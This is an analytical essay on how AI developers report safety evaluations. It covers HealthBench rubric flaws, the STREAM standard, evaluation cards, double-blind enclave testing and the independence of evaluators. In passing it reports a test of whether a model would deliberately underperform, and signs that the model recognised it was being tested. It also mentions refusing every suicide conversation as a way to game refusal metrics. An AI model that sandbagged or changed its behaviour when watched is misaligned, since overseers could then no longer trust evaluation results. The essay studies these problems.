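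Flathers and colleagues, who work at a Boston hospital, identified 610 of the 5,000 HealthBench conversations as relevant to mental health. OpenAI had not labelled the conversations by medical specialty, so a company could report a good overall score without showing how its model handled psychiatric questions. The team screened all the conversations with an AI model, and three clinicians reviewed the likely ones. The clinicians classed 19 as mainly about suicide or self-harm, which is a small number for such an important subject, and nobody could have found it from the overall score.

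Some of the results were also unwelcome to developers, because newer models scored lower than earlier ones. Claude Fable 5 scored 0.591 on these conversations, against 0.620 for Claude Opus 5, and Moonshot's Kimi K3 scored 0.568, against 0.627 for Kimi K2.6. Any company that has kept its HealthBench results can calculate its own mental health score without rerunning the test.

The most serious problem other researchers found with the rubrics is that they often miss dangerous mistakes. Farrow, Li and colleagues (*When Rubrics Fail*, 2026) took o3's answers to 500 HealthBench questions and had another AI model insert one medical error into a copy of each, such as a wrong dose or a missed drug interaction. Clinicians reviewed a sample and judged in about 80% of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. The team then graded the original and altered answers with the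 same rubric. The two answers most often tied, and HealthBench scored 0.599 on a measure where 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 means the original always scores higher.

The likely reason is that the grader follows a list of criteria, and none of them deducts points for an error the doctors did not anticipate. The errors in this experiment were planted, and the original answers may also have contained mistakes, so it does not show how often real errors go unpenalized. It does show that a high HealthBench score is weak evidence that a model's medical advice is free of serious mistakes.

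OpenAI had also released the individual grades that doctors gave when it was checking its AI grader, and these were useful too. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 of these grades and found that doctors disagreed on 22.5% of cases. Disagreement was much more likely when the conversation was ambiguous or lacked information, but no more likely when the medical evidence was uncertain. Clearer conversations might therefore reduce disagreement, although ambiguity and missing information explained only about 3% of the variation.

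A test written for many countries can also be wrong for one of them. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) had Japanese doctors adapt 79 of the conversations, changing details such as emergency numbers, drug ingredients and clinical guidelines. For criteria whose wording changed, 17.7% of the grader's verdicts differed from those it gave under a plain translation, compared with 7.3% when it graded the same thing twice.

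OpenAI's later test for clinicians, HealthBench Professional, has received similar scrutiny. *Position* (2026), a paper on the neglect of treatment outcomes in medical AI, compared the test's criteria with clinical guidelines, which supported 881 of the 985 clinical criteria and contradicted 28. *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026) examined criteria that give full marks for meeting "at least one" of several requirements. Splitting these into separate items lowered scores by up to 15.9 percentage points on the affected conversations. *GAPS* (2025), which presents a competing medical test, had already criticised the original HealthBench for not explaining why some criteria were worth more points than others.

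Most of these faults affected the scores more than the order of the models. Dixit and Hosseini's changes did not alter the ranking of six models, and the Japanese version mostly preserved the order as well. Such faults may be tolerable for someone choosing between two chatbots, but not for a company deciding whether its product has reached a launch threshold, because that decision depends on the score itself.

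HealthBench is good evidence that outsiders can find faults in a published test and gaps in its coverage. But most of the criticism above appeared in 2026, after companies had already been quoting the scores for months. HealthBench was also fairly easy to publish, because it contained no real patient data and a large profession could criticize it.

### Anthropic's test of political even-handedness

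In November 2025, Anthropic released a test of political bias, a subject with even less agreement about the right answer. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) describes 1,350 pairs of prompts that ask for the same kind of help from opposing political positions, such as an essay for each party's health policy. An AI grader checks whether the two replies are equally helpful, whether they acknowledge other views, and whether the model refuses. Anthropic published the prompts and the grader's instructions. Its best Claude model scored 95% for even-handedness, slightly behind Gemini 2.5 Pro (97%) and Grok 4 (96%) and ahead of GPT-5 (89%) and Llama 4 (66%).

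A rival could dispute several parts of this evaluation. Anthropic used one of its own models as the main grader. It also tested Claude with the standing instructions from its consumer app, which told Claude to be even-handed, but tested GPT-5 and Gemini without any. Anthropic disclosed both choices and warned that such instructions can noticeably affect the results. It also tried GPT-5 as a grader, which agreed with the Claude grader 92% of the time. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that the two graders differed most on Llama 4, partly because GPT-5 sometimes passed a reply that sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked. Meta could use the released material to argue for GPT-5's more generous grading, or OpenAI could rerun the comparison with ChatGPT's own instructions.

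The test covers mainly American politics and only one reply at a time. Anyone worried about elections elsewhere, or about a chatbot that drifts towards the user's opinions over a long conversation, would have to add those cases, but they could build on the existing test.

### Who would read the tests

Supporters of publication can answer the objection that hardly anyone would read thousands of test items by arguing that only a few people need to, if they include specialists who can find faults, rivals who can rerun the tests, and journalists who can tell everyone else.

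HealthBench supports the argument about specialists. Two people were enough to analyse the doctors' disagreements, and small academic teams did most of the other work. Flathers and colleagues note that OpenAI's rivals Anthropic and Meta have included HealthBench in their own reports, and the developers of a medical assistant ran it on their product in *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025). Using the same test makes companies' results easier to compare, provided they use the same grader and have not trained on the test.

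The evidence about journalists is weaker. Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reported that Claude was slightly behind Grok and Gemini on Anthropic's own test. But Anthropic had put those figures in its announcement, so Axios could have written much the same story even if the prompts had stayed secret.

Companies that rank models may do more to bring public tests to a wider audience. On 1 December 2026 the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis launched a safety index that combines four public tests with one of the firm's own. *Toward a safer future* (2026) describes the index, which measures whether models refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. It is meant to help people choose a model, and a customer can benefit from the four public tests without reading them. The index currently leaves out bias and manipulation, where the right response is a matter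 of judgement, and the firm lists sycophancy as something to add later.

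## The case for publishing methods and results but not the test items

On a more cautious view, developers should publish how each test works and its results but keep the items secret, since readers may not need to see them. For example, a reader can judge a 6% score on the flattery test fairly well without seeing any of the 200 conversations, if the company discloses how many there were, where they came from, how it graded them and what failure rate would have delayed the launch.

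Some items are also dangerous to publish. A question about making a pathogen more harmful, with its model answer, could help someone do it, and attackers could use a set of prompts that reliably defeats a chatbot's safeguards. Harmless items can lose their value as tests if developers train on them. Commercial sensitivity, Anthropic's other reason for redacting its reports, is a weaker reason to withhold how a test works, because the examples of sensitive information that Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives are about computing power and training.

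It is harder to settle how much information is enough to judge a result. STREAM, the proposed standard for reporting chemical and biological tests, gives the most detailed answer.

### What STREAM requires

McCaslin and colleagues consulted 23 experts from government, universities, civil society and AI companies. Their standard has 28 fields in six groups. For each field, a report gets half a point for giving the minimum and a full point for also giving all or most of the further details. In the table below, closely related fields share a row.

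| Field | Minimum (half a point) | Further details (full point) |
|---|---|---|
| **Relevance to a threat** | | |
| What the test measures | The capability, the type of attacker and the route to harm | Why the test is a suitable measure, and its main limitations |
| What a score would show | Whether the score could be strong evidence that the model has or lacks the capability | The score ranges that would show either, and whether the developer set them beforehand |
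| Example item | One item with an answer, redacted if necessary | Whether it is typical of the test |
| **Construction and grading** | | |
| Number of items | The number used | If only part of a longer test, how the developer chose them |
| Format and scoring | The form of answer, such as multiple choice | Scoring details that could change the result, and departures from the test designer's method |
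| Answer key or rubric | Who wrote it, and their qualifications | Any quality checks |
| Human graders (three fields) | Qualifications, outline of instructions, whether they knew whose answers they were grading, and whether they largely agreed | Number, recruitment, handling of disputes, and a statistic for agreement |
| AI grader (three fields) | The model, an outline of its instructions, and whether anyone checked it against other graders | Any modifications, an example prompt, and a statistic for agreement |
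| **Elicitation** | | |
| Model version | Which versions the developer tested, and whether one was the released version | If none was, how their abilities differ from the released version's |
| Safeguards | Which were active, and whether testers tried to get around them | How hard they tried, or why they did not |
| Methods | A list covering prompts, tools and sampling | Fuller descriptions, with limits on time or tokens |
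| **Performance** | | |
| Main result | A suitable summary, such as the mean or maximum score | Why the developer chose it |
| Uncertainty | A confidence interval or similar measure | The number of runs |
| Other conditions | Results under major variations, or a statement that there were none | Summary figures for each, or a reason for not trying any |
| **Comparison** | | |
| Human baseline (three fields) | Number and qualifications of participants, their scores, time allowed and resources | Recruitment, uncertainty, incentives, and differences from the AI's test |
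| No human baseline (two fields) | The reason, and another point of comparison | Support for both |
| **Interpretation** | | |
| Conclusion | The level of risk, and how it affected decisions | How much each test contributed |
| What would have changed it | The results that would have led to a different conclusion | Whether the developer recorded these in advance |
| Outlook | Likely improvement over the next few months | The reasoning, and when a model might reach the next threshold |
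| Time for review | Some indication of how long staff had before release | A rough figure |
| Disagreements | Whether there were any | What they were, and how the company handled them |

Most fields take a sentence or two. Those about what a score would show are harder to fill in because the developer has to commit to an interpretation. In one of the standard's invented examples, a developer decides beforehand that a score below 60%, the level of science undergraduates, would be strong evidence that a model lacks expert troubleshooting skills. A higher score would be only weak evidence that it has them, since answering multiple-choice questions is probably much easier than helping in a real laboratory. In another, the developer tells the British and American government institutes in advance that any three of five specified results would raise the model's risk rating.

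STREAM lets a developer black out the dangerous parts of an example item, as long as readers can still see how complex the task is. One such item omits the pathogen's name and about 600 words of laboratory steps, but shows the question's structure and places it at the 54th percentile for difficulty. The developer can give an independent body any details too sensitive to publish even in redacted form, and it loses no points if its report includes that body's statement.

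McCaslin and colleagues set a strict pass mark because they think a report that falls short of full marks on any field does not give outsiders enough information for independent scrutiny. They included the half points to recognise developers' partial efforts.

### How three model reports scored

In October 2025, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who co-wrote STREAM, used it to score three model reports in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* The reports, all from spring 2025, covered OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They were among the most detailed available, so they probably show the better reporting practice of the time. The companies had written them before STREAM existed.

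For most tests, two of the researchers scored the report separately and then settled their differences with the third. They sent their findings to the companies for comment. They counted 23 criteria, apparently because some of the 28 fields are alternatives to each other. At least one report met 16 of the 23 in part or in full, and eight in full.

No single report came close to that combined total. The best-documented tests in the Gemini report at least partly met 5 of the 19 criteria that applied to them, and the best in the Opus 4 report met 11 of 23. The o3 report met 11 of 20 for a test of laboratory protocols and 8 of 22 for a set of long-form questions about biological risk.

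The companies often left out different information. For example, all three used a version of SecureBio's virology test, but Google gave confidence intervals without human scores, while OpenAI and Anthropic gave human scores without labelled confidence intervals. Each could have improved its report by adding what the others had included.

Google compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could tell that it had improved but not whether it was good enough to worry about. Reed and colleagues added published scores for human experts and found that the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly level with them on the other three. The virology comparison is rough because the experts had taken a harder version of the test.

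No report met seven of the criteria, even in part. The main gaps were:

- **Example items.** The Opus 4 report described a private test of 33 questions on biological weapons, but readers could not tell whether the questions required the model to recall facts or to plan. One redacted example would have helped a lot, with little risk of contamination.
- **Elicitation.** The reports gave some basic information, but not enough for readers to judge whether more effort would have raised the scores.
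- **Results that would have changed the conclusion.** Anthropic published thresholds for individual tests, but did not explain how a different set of results would have combined into a higher risk rating.

Reed and colleagues had the impression that reports were becoming more detailed, and three reports from 2025 are weak evidence of current practice. But the last of these gaps partly remains. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, from November 2026, describes a biology exercise in which 13 of 16 participants in one scenario thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without it would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for Claude Opus 5.5. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, agreed with Anthropic that the model had not crossed the company's second biology threshold, but still wanted to know what kind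 of higher number would have.

### Cards that show what is missing

STREAM produces a long report on one subject. Other researchers have tried to design short summaries that cover many tests and let readers compare them.

*EvalCards* (Dhar, Sánchez Villegas and colleagues, 2025) reviews 68 papers about evaluation reporting and groups the problems into three kinds: readers often cannot reproduce results, cannot find or understand them, or cannot hold anyone responsible for them. It proposes a brief card that links each score to its benchmark, metric and prompting method, and lists the languages tested, any safety results and any outside risk assessments.

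Empty boxes on the card are informative too. When the researchers filled in a card for Qwen3-4B-Base, a small Chinese model, it had 11 capability scores, six of them without a metric, and the sections for safety tests and outside assessments were blank. Dhar and colleagues also want each card to link to a form for challenging its claims, name the team responsible for replying and give a timetable for decisions. Readers who spot a mistake would then have a place to report it, which the other proposals mostly neglect to provide.

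Evaluation Cards is a separate project with a confusingly similar name. Reuel and colleagues drew its schema from 52 papers and from interviews with evaluators, engineers and policy staff (10 people according to the abstract, 12 according to the main text). They doubted that developers would fill in yet another form, so their system collects information automatically from existing databases and leaderboards. It shows readers four signals about a result:

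- **Reproducibility:** whether the record includes the basic settings that somebody would need to run the test again.
- **Completeness:** how much of a 28-field description of the benchmark is available, including its purpose and known limitations.
- **Provenance:** whether the score came from the model's developer or an outsider, and what risks the benchmark itself carries.
- **Comparability:** whether scores for the same test differ by more than 5% between set-ups or between organisations.

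Readers can choose between a technical view and a plain-language one. The technical view might list the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's replies are, as missing. Readers of the plain-language view see instead that nobody has documented how the model was prompted.

Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of results lacked a basic setting, and that the median benchmark, out of 635, had only 10.7% of its description filled in. Of the model-benchmark pairs, 98.2% had results from only one party, so readers could rarely check one organisation's score against another's. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Some of those differences may be due to chance, because the 5% cut-off ignores sampling error.

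The completeness figure probably makes benchmark designers look worse than they are. Only 211 of the 635 benchmarks had a matching record in the database that supplies most of the descriptions, so many fields may be empty because nobody had collected the information. Settings could also have gone missing when the system copied scores from leaderboards.

A smaller comparison, of 180 pairings that both the developer and an outsider had reported, is more informative about developers. The outsiders' records contained 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers' contained none. Outsiders also left out most settings, but a developer knows its own settings and could publish them with almost no effort.

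### Four more reporting lists

Since May 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and an international group of governments have each published recommendations on evaluations, and there is another set on the Canadian government's website. All four sets overlap considerably with STREAM, but each adds something to it.

OpenAI's playbook for outside evaluators says a report should begin with the claim the test is meant to support, because the right set-up depends on the claim. For example, a shared harness suits a comparison between models but may understate what any one of them can do. The playbook also puts more weight than STREAM on checks for distorted results. It cites a test by the evaluation group Apollo Research of whether GPT-5.5 would deliberately underperform when a high score might lead to restrictions on it. Reassuringly, the model still answered almost everything correctly. But in 52% of the samples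 Apollo found moderate or stronger signs, not visible in the scores, that the model suspected its alignment was being tested, so the good behaviour may not carry over to real use.

Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) covers what a model tends to do. Its examples include a user who wants instructions for self-harm and another who asks about the right dose of a drug. According to Caroline Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*, Anthropic recommends checking AI graders against human experts, reporting statistical uncertainty and documenting the test configuration so others can reproduce the result.

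The Canadian guidance, AAIMES Network's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, has the clearest account of selective disclosure. Under this guidance, openness is the default, but evaluators should withhold datasets with dangerous contents, successful attack methods, and enough of the test items to limit contamination. They should replace a dangerous dataset with a description of how they built and checked it, perhaps adding some invented examples. The public should get enough information to understand the result, trusted bodies such as governments can see more, and the developer may need full details of a weakness to fix it.

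The same guidance recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. A model that gets 83 out of 100 questions right has a 95% interval of 74% to 89%, so another model that gets 87 right may be no better.

In July 2026 the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the United States, the United Kingdom and the European Union, issued guidance on automated tests. *Best Practice* is mainly about running tests well, and it tells evaluators to keep full logs rather than publish them. Under one of its rules, evaluators who adjust their prompts to improve a score should do so on one set of items, typically 70–80% of the total, and take the final score from a separate set, because using the same items for both tends to make the score too high. Readers could easily check from a report whether evaluators had followed this rule.

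| | McCaslin and colleagues (STREAM) | OpenAI | Anthropic | AAIMES Network (Canada) | International Network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim tested | Capability and related threat | Capability, safeguards or comparison | Tendency to cause or contribute to harm | Purpose and context of use | Objective and exact definition of what the test measures |
| Items | Number, format and one example | Enough to show which skills or failures they test | Realistic risks, including long conversations | Description of the dataset, with sensitive items held back | Coverage, difficulty and separate sets for tuning and scoring |
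| Harness | Version, safeguards, prompts and tools | Version, safeguards, tools and harness | Test configuration | Version, settings and prompts | Version, provider, prompts and safeguards |
| Budget | Time and token limits | Tokens, attempts, time and cost | Part of the configuration | No separate item | Reasoning effort and number of attempts |
| Grader | Identity, instructions and agreement with others | Scoring method | Checks against human experts | Rubric or prompt, and human checks | Rubric, and checks against people on a sample |
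| Uncertainty | Interval and number of runs | Whether the score is only a lower bound | Statistical uncertainty | Confidence interval | Standard error or interval |
| Validity checks | Limitations and results under other conditions | Shortcuts, refusals, contamination, faulty tasks, underperformance and evaluation awareness | Whether the metric measures the intended behaviour | Limitations, grading errors and conflicts of interest | Cheating, refusals, evaluation awareness and technical faults |
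| Link to release decision | Conclusion, its effect, and what would have changed it | No separate item | Treats results as an input to release, without a set format | An aim, but no separate item | Out of scope |

The biggest gap is in the last row, where only STREAM requires a developer to explain how the results affected its decision and what other results would have changed it. A company could follow OpenAI's list closely and still leave readers unsure whether a worse score would have delayed the launch. That was one of Zach Stein-Perlman's main complaints in *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*.

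### Whether a description can reveal a bad test

STREAM grades how an evaluation is reported. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that a report can fully meet the standard while describing a badly flawed evaluation, if it gives readers enough information to notice the flaws. The case for withholding test items therefore depends heavily on whether readers can notice such flaws from the report alone.

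Outsiders can notice some flaws in an evaluation without seeing its questions. A good description shows whether the sample is small, whether anyone checked the grader, and whether the test leaves out something important. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* said that existing tests arguably miss physical obstacles to making a weapon, which sceptics consider important. A critic does not need the questions to make that argument. But Epoch AI could not tell exactly what some evaluations measured, and a fuller description would have helped.

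The virology test in the o3 report is a harder case. OpenAI reported that o3 and its predecessor o1 had both scored 59%, which suggested no progress. The report disclosed that the models had to pick a single correct answer to each question. When SecureBio later ran the version it recommends, in which a model has to identify every correct answer, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier format may have hidden the improvement because both models had reached its ceiling. An expert might have suspected this from OpenAI's description, but showing it required access to the questions.

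HealthBench is stronger evidence against relying on descriptions. OpenAI's description of the test did not reveal how often its rubrics missed planted medical errors. Farrow and colleagues needed the questions and rubrics to discover this.

It would also help readers if developers had to state and defend the assumptions behind their tests, as Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that regulators require in *Declare and Justify*. These assumptions include that the developer has thought of all the important threats, that the test is a good stand-in for the real task, and that the testers drew out the model's full ability. Barnett and Thiergart think developers cannot yet justify many of them well. A list of the assumptions would give critics specific claims to challenge, but it would not expose faults the developer had missed.

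A random sample of items would help with that. Suppose 20 of the 200 conversations in the flattery test have a faulty note about the user's mistake, so the grader marks them wrongly. One example item, the minimum under STREAM, has a 10% chance of being faulty. If an outsider drew 20 conversations at random and the company published them, the sample would have about an 89% chance of including at least one faulty conversation, and the other 180 would still be secret. If only two of the 200 were faulty, the chance would fall to 19%. A sample of this size can therefore reveal common faults but will usually miss rare ones, even if readers recognise every fault they see.

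Descriptions therefore expose weaknesses in a test's design better than they expose mistakes in its items or grading. If the rest of the items stay secret, someone outside the company has to read them on the public's behalf, as STREAM provides for the most sensitive details.

### Adapting the standards to product behaviour

Several of these standards do not fit the tests that matter most to ordinary users. STREAM covers only chemical and biological benchmarks. It says it should extend fairly easily to hacking and to AI systems that improve themselves, but neither is everyday behaviour. OpenAI's playbook leaves open how outsiders should evaluate claims about what a model tends to do, and the International Network excludes tests of such tendencies from its guidance. The Canadian guidance and the two card proposals are general enough to include these tests, but they don't explain how to report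 a test of flattery.

Much of STREAM would carry over unchanged, such as the fields for the number of items, uncertainty and checks on graders. Other parts would need rewriting. A report on the flattery test would describe the users at risk, their situations and what a good reply looks like, instead of an attacker and a route to harm. In the section on elicitation, the company would have to explain how closely the test resembled real use, including the product's standing instructions, its memory and the length of the conversations. It would also need to give the date of the test and rerun it after changing any of these.

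There is no obvious human expert score for avoiding flattery, so the model's previous release may be the best point of comparison. For users in distress, a company could ask clinicians to reply to the same conversations as the model, then have graders score both sets of replies without knowing which were which.

A report would usually need two figures for its main result. As Ryan reports, Anthropic warns that a model could do well on a refusal-based test by declining every conversation about suicide, which would leave a person in crisis without help. The company therefore recommends measuring how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it rejects harmless ones. A model could similarly do well on a flattery test by criticizing everything, so the report should give the rate of unjustified criticism next to the rate of flattery.

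For behaviour tests, readers need the exact wording of the rubric, not just an outline. The outline "The grader checks whether the reply mentions the flaw" could describe either the original rubric for the flattery test or the looser one, but the chatbot met its threshold only under the looser one. A company can publish the exact wording while keeping the conversations secret.

The argument that publishing test items is dangerous mostly doesn't apply to this kind of test. A business plan that counts its customers twice cannot help anyone build a weapon, and a company could redact the few details in a self-harm test that might be dangerous. A company would need other reasons to withhold these items, mainly that developers might train on them or that they contain real users' conversations. The second reason doesn't apply if the company's staff invented the conversations.

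## The case for disclosure to selected outsiders

Supporters of this approach say that developers who will not publish their tests should still give them in full to selected evaluators, auditors or officials, who agree to keep them confidential and then tell the public what they found. They argue that this keeps trade secrets and dangerous material confidential and preserves the usefulness of the tests, while giving the public an opinion from someone other than the developer.

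With the flattery test, an auditor could read all 200 conversations, check the note about each user's mistake, regrade the replies and report how many the company's grader had wrongly passed. The conversations would stay out of training data. They could even come from real users, although the company would need a lawful way to share them with the auditor.

OpenAI already has outsiders review how it evaluates and interprets risk, in addition to outside groups that run their own tests. In October 2026, Scale AI and a US government centre announced DualChem, a test of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or harmful purposes. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, the roughly 30 leading models Scale tested were generally about 50% accurate and answered most questions even when they identified the potential for harm. Scale withholds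 the test data so that models cannot learn it, but the results are public.

Unlike the flattery test, DualChem belongs to outsiders. To run a test like that on an unreleased or proprietary model, two organisations have to combine their confidential material.

### What each side wants to hide

Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, call this the mutual privacy problem. The model's owner and the evaluator each have a private set, the information they want to keep from the other, and a required set, the information they may need from the other. A privacy problem exists if one side's required set overlaps with the other's private set, and it is mutual if this happens in both directions.

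| | Wants to keep private | May need from the other side |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model's weights (the numbers that make it work), design, training methods and data, exact version, and details of its safeguards | Assurance that testers are following the agreed rules and have good security |
| Evaluator | Test items, methods and metrics | The exact version, a copy without safeguards, training data, the model's internal workings, and the probabilities it gives to possible next words |

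Some of these conflicts are fairly easy to settle. An arbitrary ID number could show that the tested version is the one customers get, without revealing anything else about it. A copy without safeguards is harder to hand over, because it will help with requests that the public version refuses. But evaluators need one to find out the worst the model can do.

Evaluators have reasons to hide their methods as well as their questions. Bucknall and colleagues compare the problem to the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software recognised the official test from details such as the position of the steering wheel and cut pollution only while the test was running. An AI developer might not need to detect the test, since it usually knows when outsiders are testing and controls the system throughout.

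The developer does not usually need to read the test items. It wants to know that testers are behaving properly, but Bucknall and colleagues point out that monitoring them could reveal the items anyway.

### Contracts, intermediaries and secure hardware

Outside evaluators usually send their prompts through the developer's API. The US telecommunications agency NTIA noted in 2024 that this access reduces the risk to a developer's trade secrets and to its controls against misuse. It gives the evaluator much less protection, because the developer's computers receive every prompt.

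A developer can promise not to store the prompts. Isaac, Messing and Lum write in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (2026) that contracts and no-logging rules have long kept outsiders' prompts confidential. But evaluators may have no way to check that a developer has kept its promise. The creators of ARC-AGI, a reasoning test, ran OpenAI's o3 only on a "semi-private" set of questions and held back the fully private set.

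Bucknall and colleagues suggest three alternatives. A neutral intermediary could see everything and pass each side only what it needs, if developers were willing to give up some control and both sides trusted the intermediary. Cryptography might one day be used to prove that a developer was not logging prompts, but in early 2025 they knew of no work on this. The third alternative, secure hardware, has since made the most progress.

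A secure enclave is a protected environment on a computer chip that encrypts its memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. In 2024 the non-profit OpenMined tested one with Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute. *Enabling External Scrutiny of AI Systems with Privacy-Enhancing Technologies* (2025) reports that the evaluation took under two hours, but the model was GPT-2 and the biology questions were public, so neither side had confidential information to protect.

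Google DeepMind and its partners announced the first test with real secrets on both sides in August 2026. Trask, Messing and colleagues (2026), in *Double Blind Evals*, describe how it works:

1. One side starts an enclave on a cloud computer. This gives it the power to switch the enclave off, but no other privileges.
2. The chip signs a record of the software it is running, and both sides check that this is the software they agreed on.
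3. The developer uploads its model and the code that runs it. The evaluator uploads its prompts and its own code.
4. Each side reads the other's code, with any secret parts blacked out. A program checks that the blacked-out parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.
5. Once both sides approve, the enclave runs the test and releases the results to whoever they have chosen.

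AVERI, Miles Brundage's auditing institute, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite with unused prompts from the AILuminate benchmark, and Singapore's AI safety institute tested it with prompts about harmful content in Singapore. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google DeepMind could not see the prompts or the replies. The AILuminate prompts covered self-harm and hate speech as well as weapons, so the method can be used for some everyday risks too.

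The evaluators still had to trust Google to some extent. An enclave protects its users as long as the cloud company and the chip manufacturer do not collude against them, and here Google was both the cloud company and the developer under test. Google's services also signed and verified the record of the software. Some of Gemini's code was proprietary and too difficult to replace, so AVERI accepted that nobody could inspect or automatically check all of it. Trask and colleagues acknowledge these weaknesses and expect to work on them. They say legal agreements and code review are now a bigger obstacle than computing power, although larger models will need many machines linked together.

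The technical report describes how the test ran but does not give Gemini's scores, so readers cannot tell how the model behaved. For a double-blind test of flattery, the company would also have to put its app's standing instructions, memory and filters into the enclave.

Hiding the test from the developer can also make it worse. After METR audited one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped find more concerning behaviour if it had known more about METR's approach. Bucknall and colleagues reply that developers could give evaluators more information about the model instead. Evaluators might waste some time rediscovering what the developer already knew, but they would keep their independence.

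### Results before and after safeguards

The selected outsiders could also be government officials. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, propose that companies test each model both without its safeguards and with them, and give both sets of results to approved government bodies. A test without safeguards estimates how much harm somebody could do after getting around them or stealing the model, while a test with safeguards checks whether the released version refuses dangerous requests. The right decision depends on both results:

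| | Refuses dangerous requests | Often complies |
|---|---|---|
| **No dangerous abilities** | Probably safe to release, even for download | May be safe, but the safeguards need work before a more capable model arrives |
| **Dangerous abilities** | May be safe through an API, if the company protects the weights | Not safe to release until the safeguards improve |

Bowen and colleagues tried this on four models. They estimated ability with about 400 multiple-choice chemistry questions and measured compliance with 39 more openly dangerous ones. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had similar ability, at 70–75% accuracy, but GPT-4o complied with about half of the dangerous requests and o1 with only 10–15%. A report on ability alone would have made them look similarly risky. The compliance rates are imprecise with so few requests, but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance. The researchers had to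 estimate ability from the released models because they had no access to versions without safeguards.

They found that companies rarely reported both results, used inconsistent methods and often gave too little detail. OpenAI's card for o1 was the best of those they reviewed, and compared the model before and after safeguards. Google covered only the version of Gemini 1.5 with safeguards, and said refusals had increased but not by how much. Anthropic tested "low-refusal" versions of its models but did not define the term or report results with safeguards. Meta summed up its weapons tests of Llama 3.1 in one vague sentence, and DeepSeek's card for its V3 model had no safety evaluation. All these models are now old, so the findings are better evidence of what public reports can omit than of what companies leave out today.

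Bowen and colleagues would still have companies tell the public at least whether a model had crossed each danger threshold. If publishing more detail would be risky, the company would give its full methods and results to a government AI safety institute, which would write a summary for the system card. The company would also give officials access to the version of the model without safeguards so they could run their own tests. Officials already receive fuller reports than the public does under the EU's code of practice and, for some risks from internal use, under SB 53.

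One objection is that a company needs only one good argument that its model is safe. If the model cannot help build a weapon, it may not matter whether it refuses to. Bowen and colleagues answer that the refusal results show whether the safeguards are likely to work on a later model that could help build one. Another objection is that a company might have to create a version without safeguards just for the test, and that somebody could steal it. Bowen and colleagues think strict security can deal with this risk.

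The proposal is mainly about deliberate misuse, so it does not fully apply to flattery. The closest equivalent would be to report results for both the bare model and the finished product. If a chatbot's failure rate stayed at 6% only because it was instructed not to flatter, other companies building on the same model would want to know.

### Evaluators who depend on developers

Selective disclosure relies on outsiders being willing to report bad news about a company that can refuse to work with them again. Pre-release testing in the United States is still largely voluntary. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) quotes Lawrence Chan, formerly of METR, on what this means for evaluators: "you have to stay on their good side."

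Developers also control how much time evaluators get. SecureBio agreed to test OpenAI's Astra model in five business days and ended up with four, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted, says an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio had to reduce the scope of its work. Other testers told Axios that they often share a single connection to the model and quickly reach its usage cap.

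Some of the dependence is not financial. METR does not take payment from AI companies, but it has disclosed that free computing and access to unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. It shares a research centre with some AI company staff, and some people on the project it was reporting on had close personal relationships with employees of AI companies. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that evaluators from the consulting firm Accenture would work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. Accenture has a separate arrangement to promote Anthropic's tools to other companies. NPR found that neither company's press release mentioned this possible conflict of interest.

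Evaluators with no such ties would be hard to find. The field has only a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British safety consultancy, told NPR that people with the right expertise have probably had contact with the companies during their careers. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher, pointed out that academics, government agencies and civil society groups can evaluate models too.

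Under AEF-1, evaluators should disclose conflicts of interest and the conditions they worked under. The public knows about SecureBio's four days through such disclosure, but it did not get SecureBio more time. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, wants the law to require outside evaluations and set how extensive they must be. A legal right to adequate time and access would probably make evaluators more independent than disclosure alone would, since they would no longer depend on an invitation. But Bucknall and colleagues warn that a badly written requirement could go too far and weaken the models' security.

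### What evaluators can do with access

Several leading companies have now promised to give outside evaluators access to their models. Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) examines how to make the results useful. Four days with a model may not be long enough to learn much, and more time won't help if the model behaves well only because it detects that it is being tested. Apollo Research (2026) argues that evaluators need deeper access for this reason, including to a model's internal workings.

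METR's report on the Hugging Face incident, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), illustrates how much an evaluator with unusually deep access can publish. Three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI and received about 1,300 transcripts, which OpenAI said were unredacted. They were free to publish the general scope and terms of the work, but OpenAI could remove any other non-public information.

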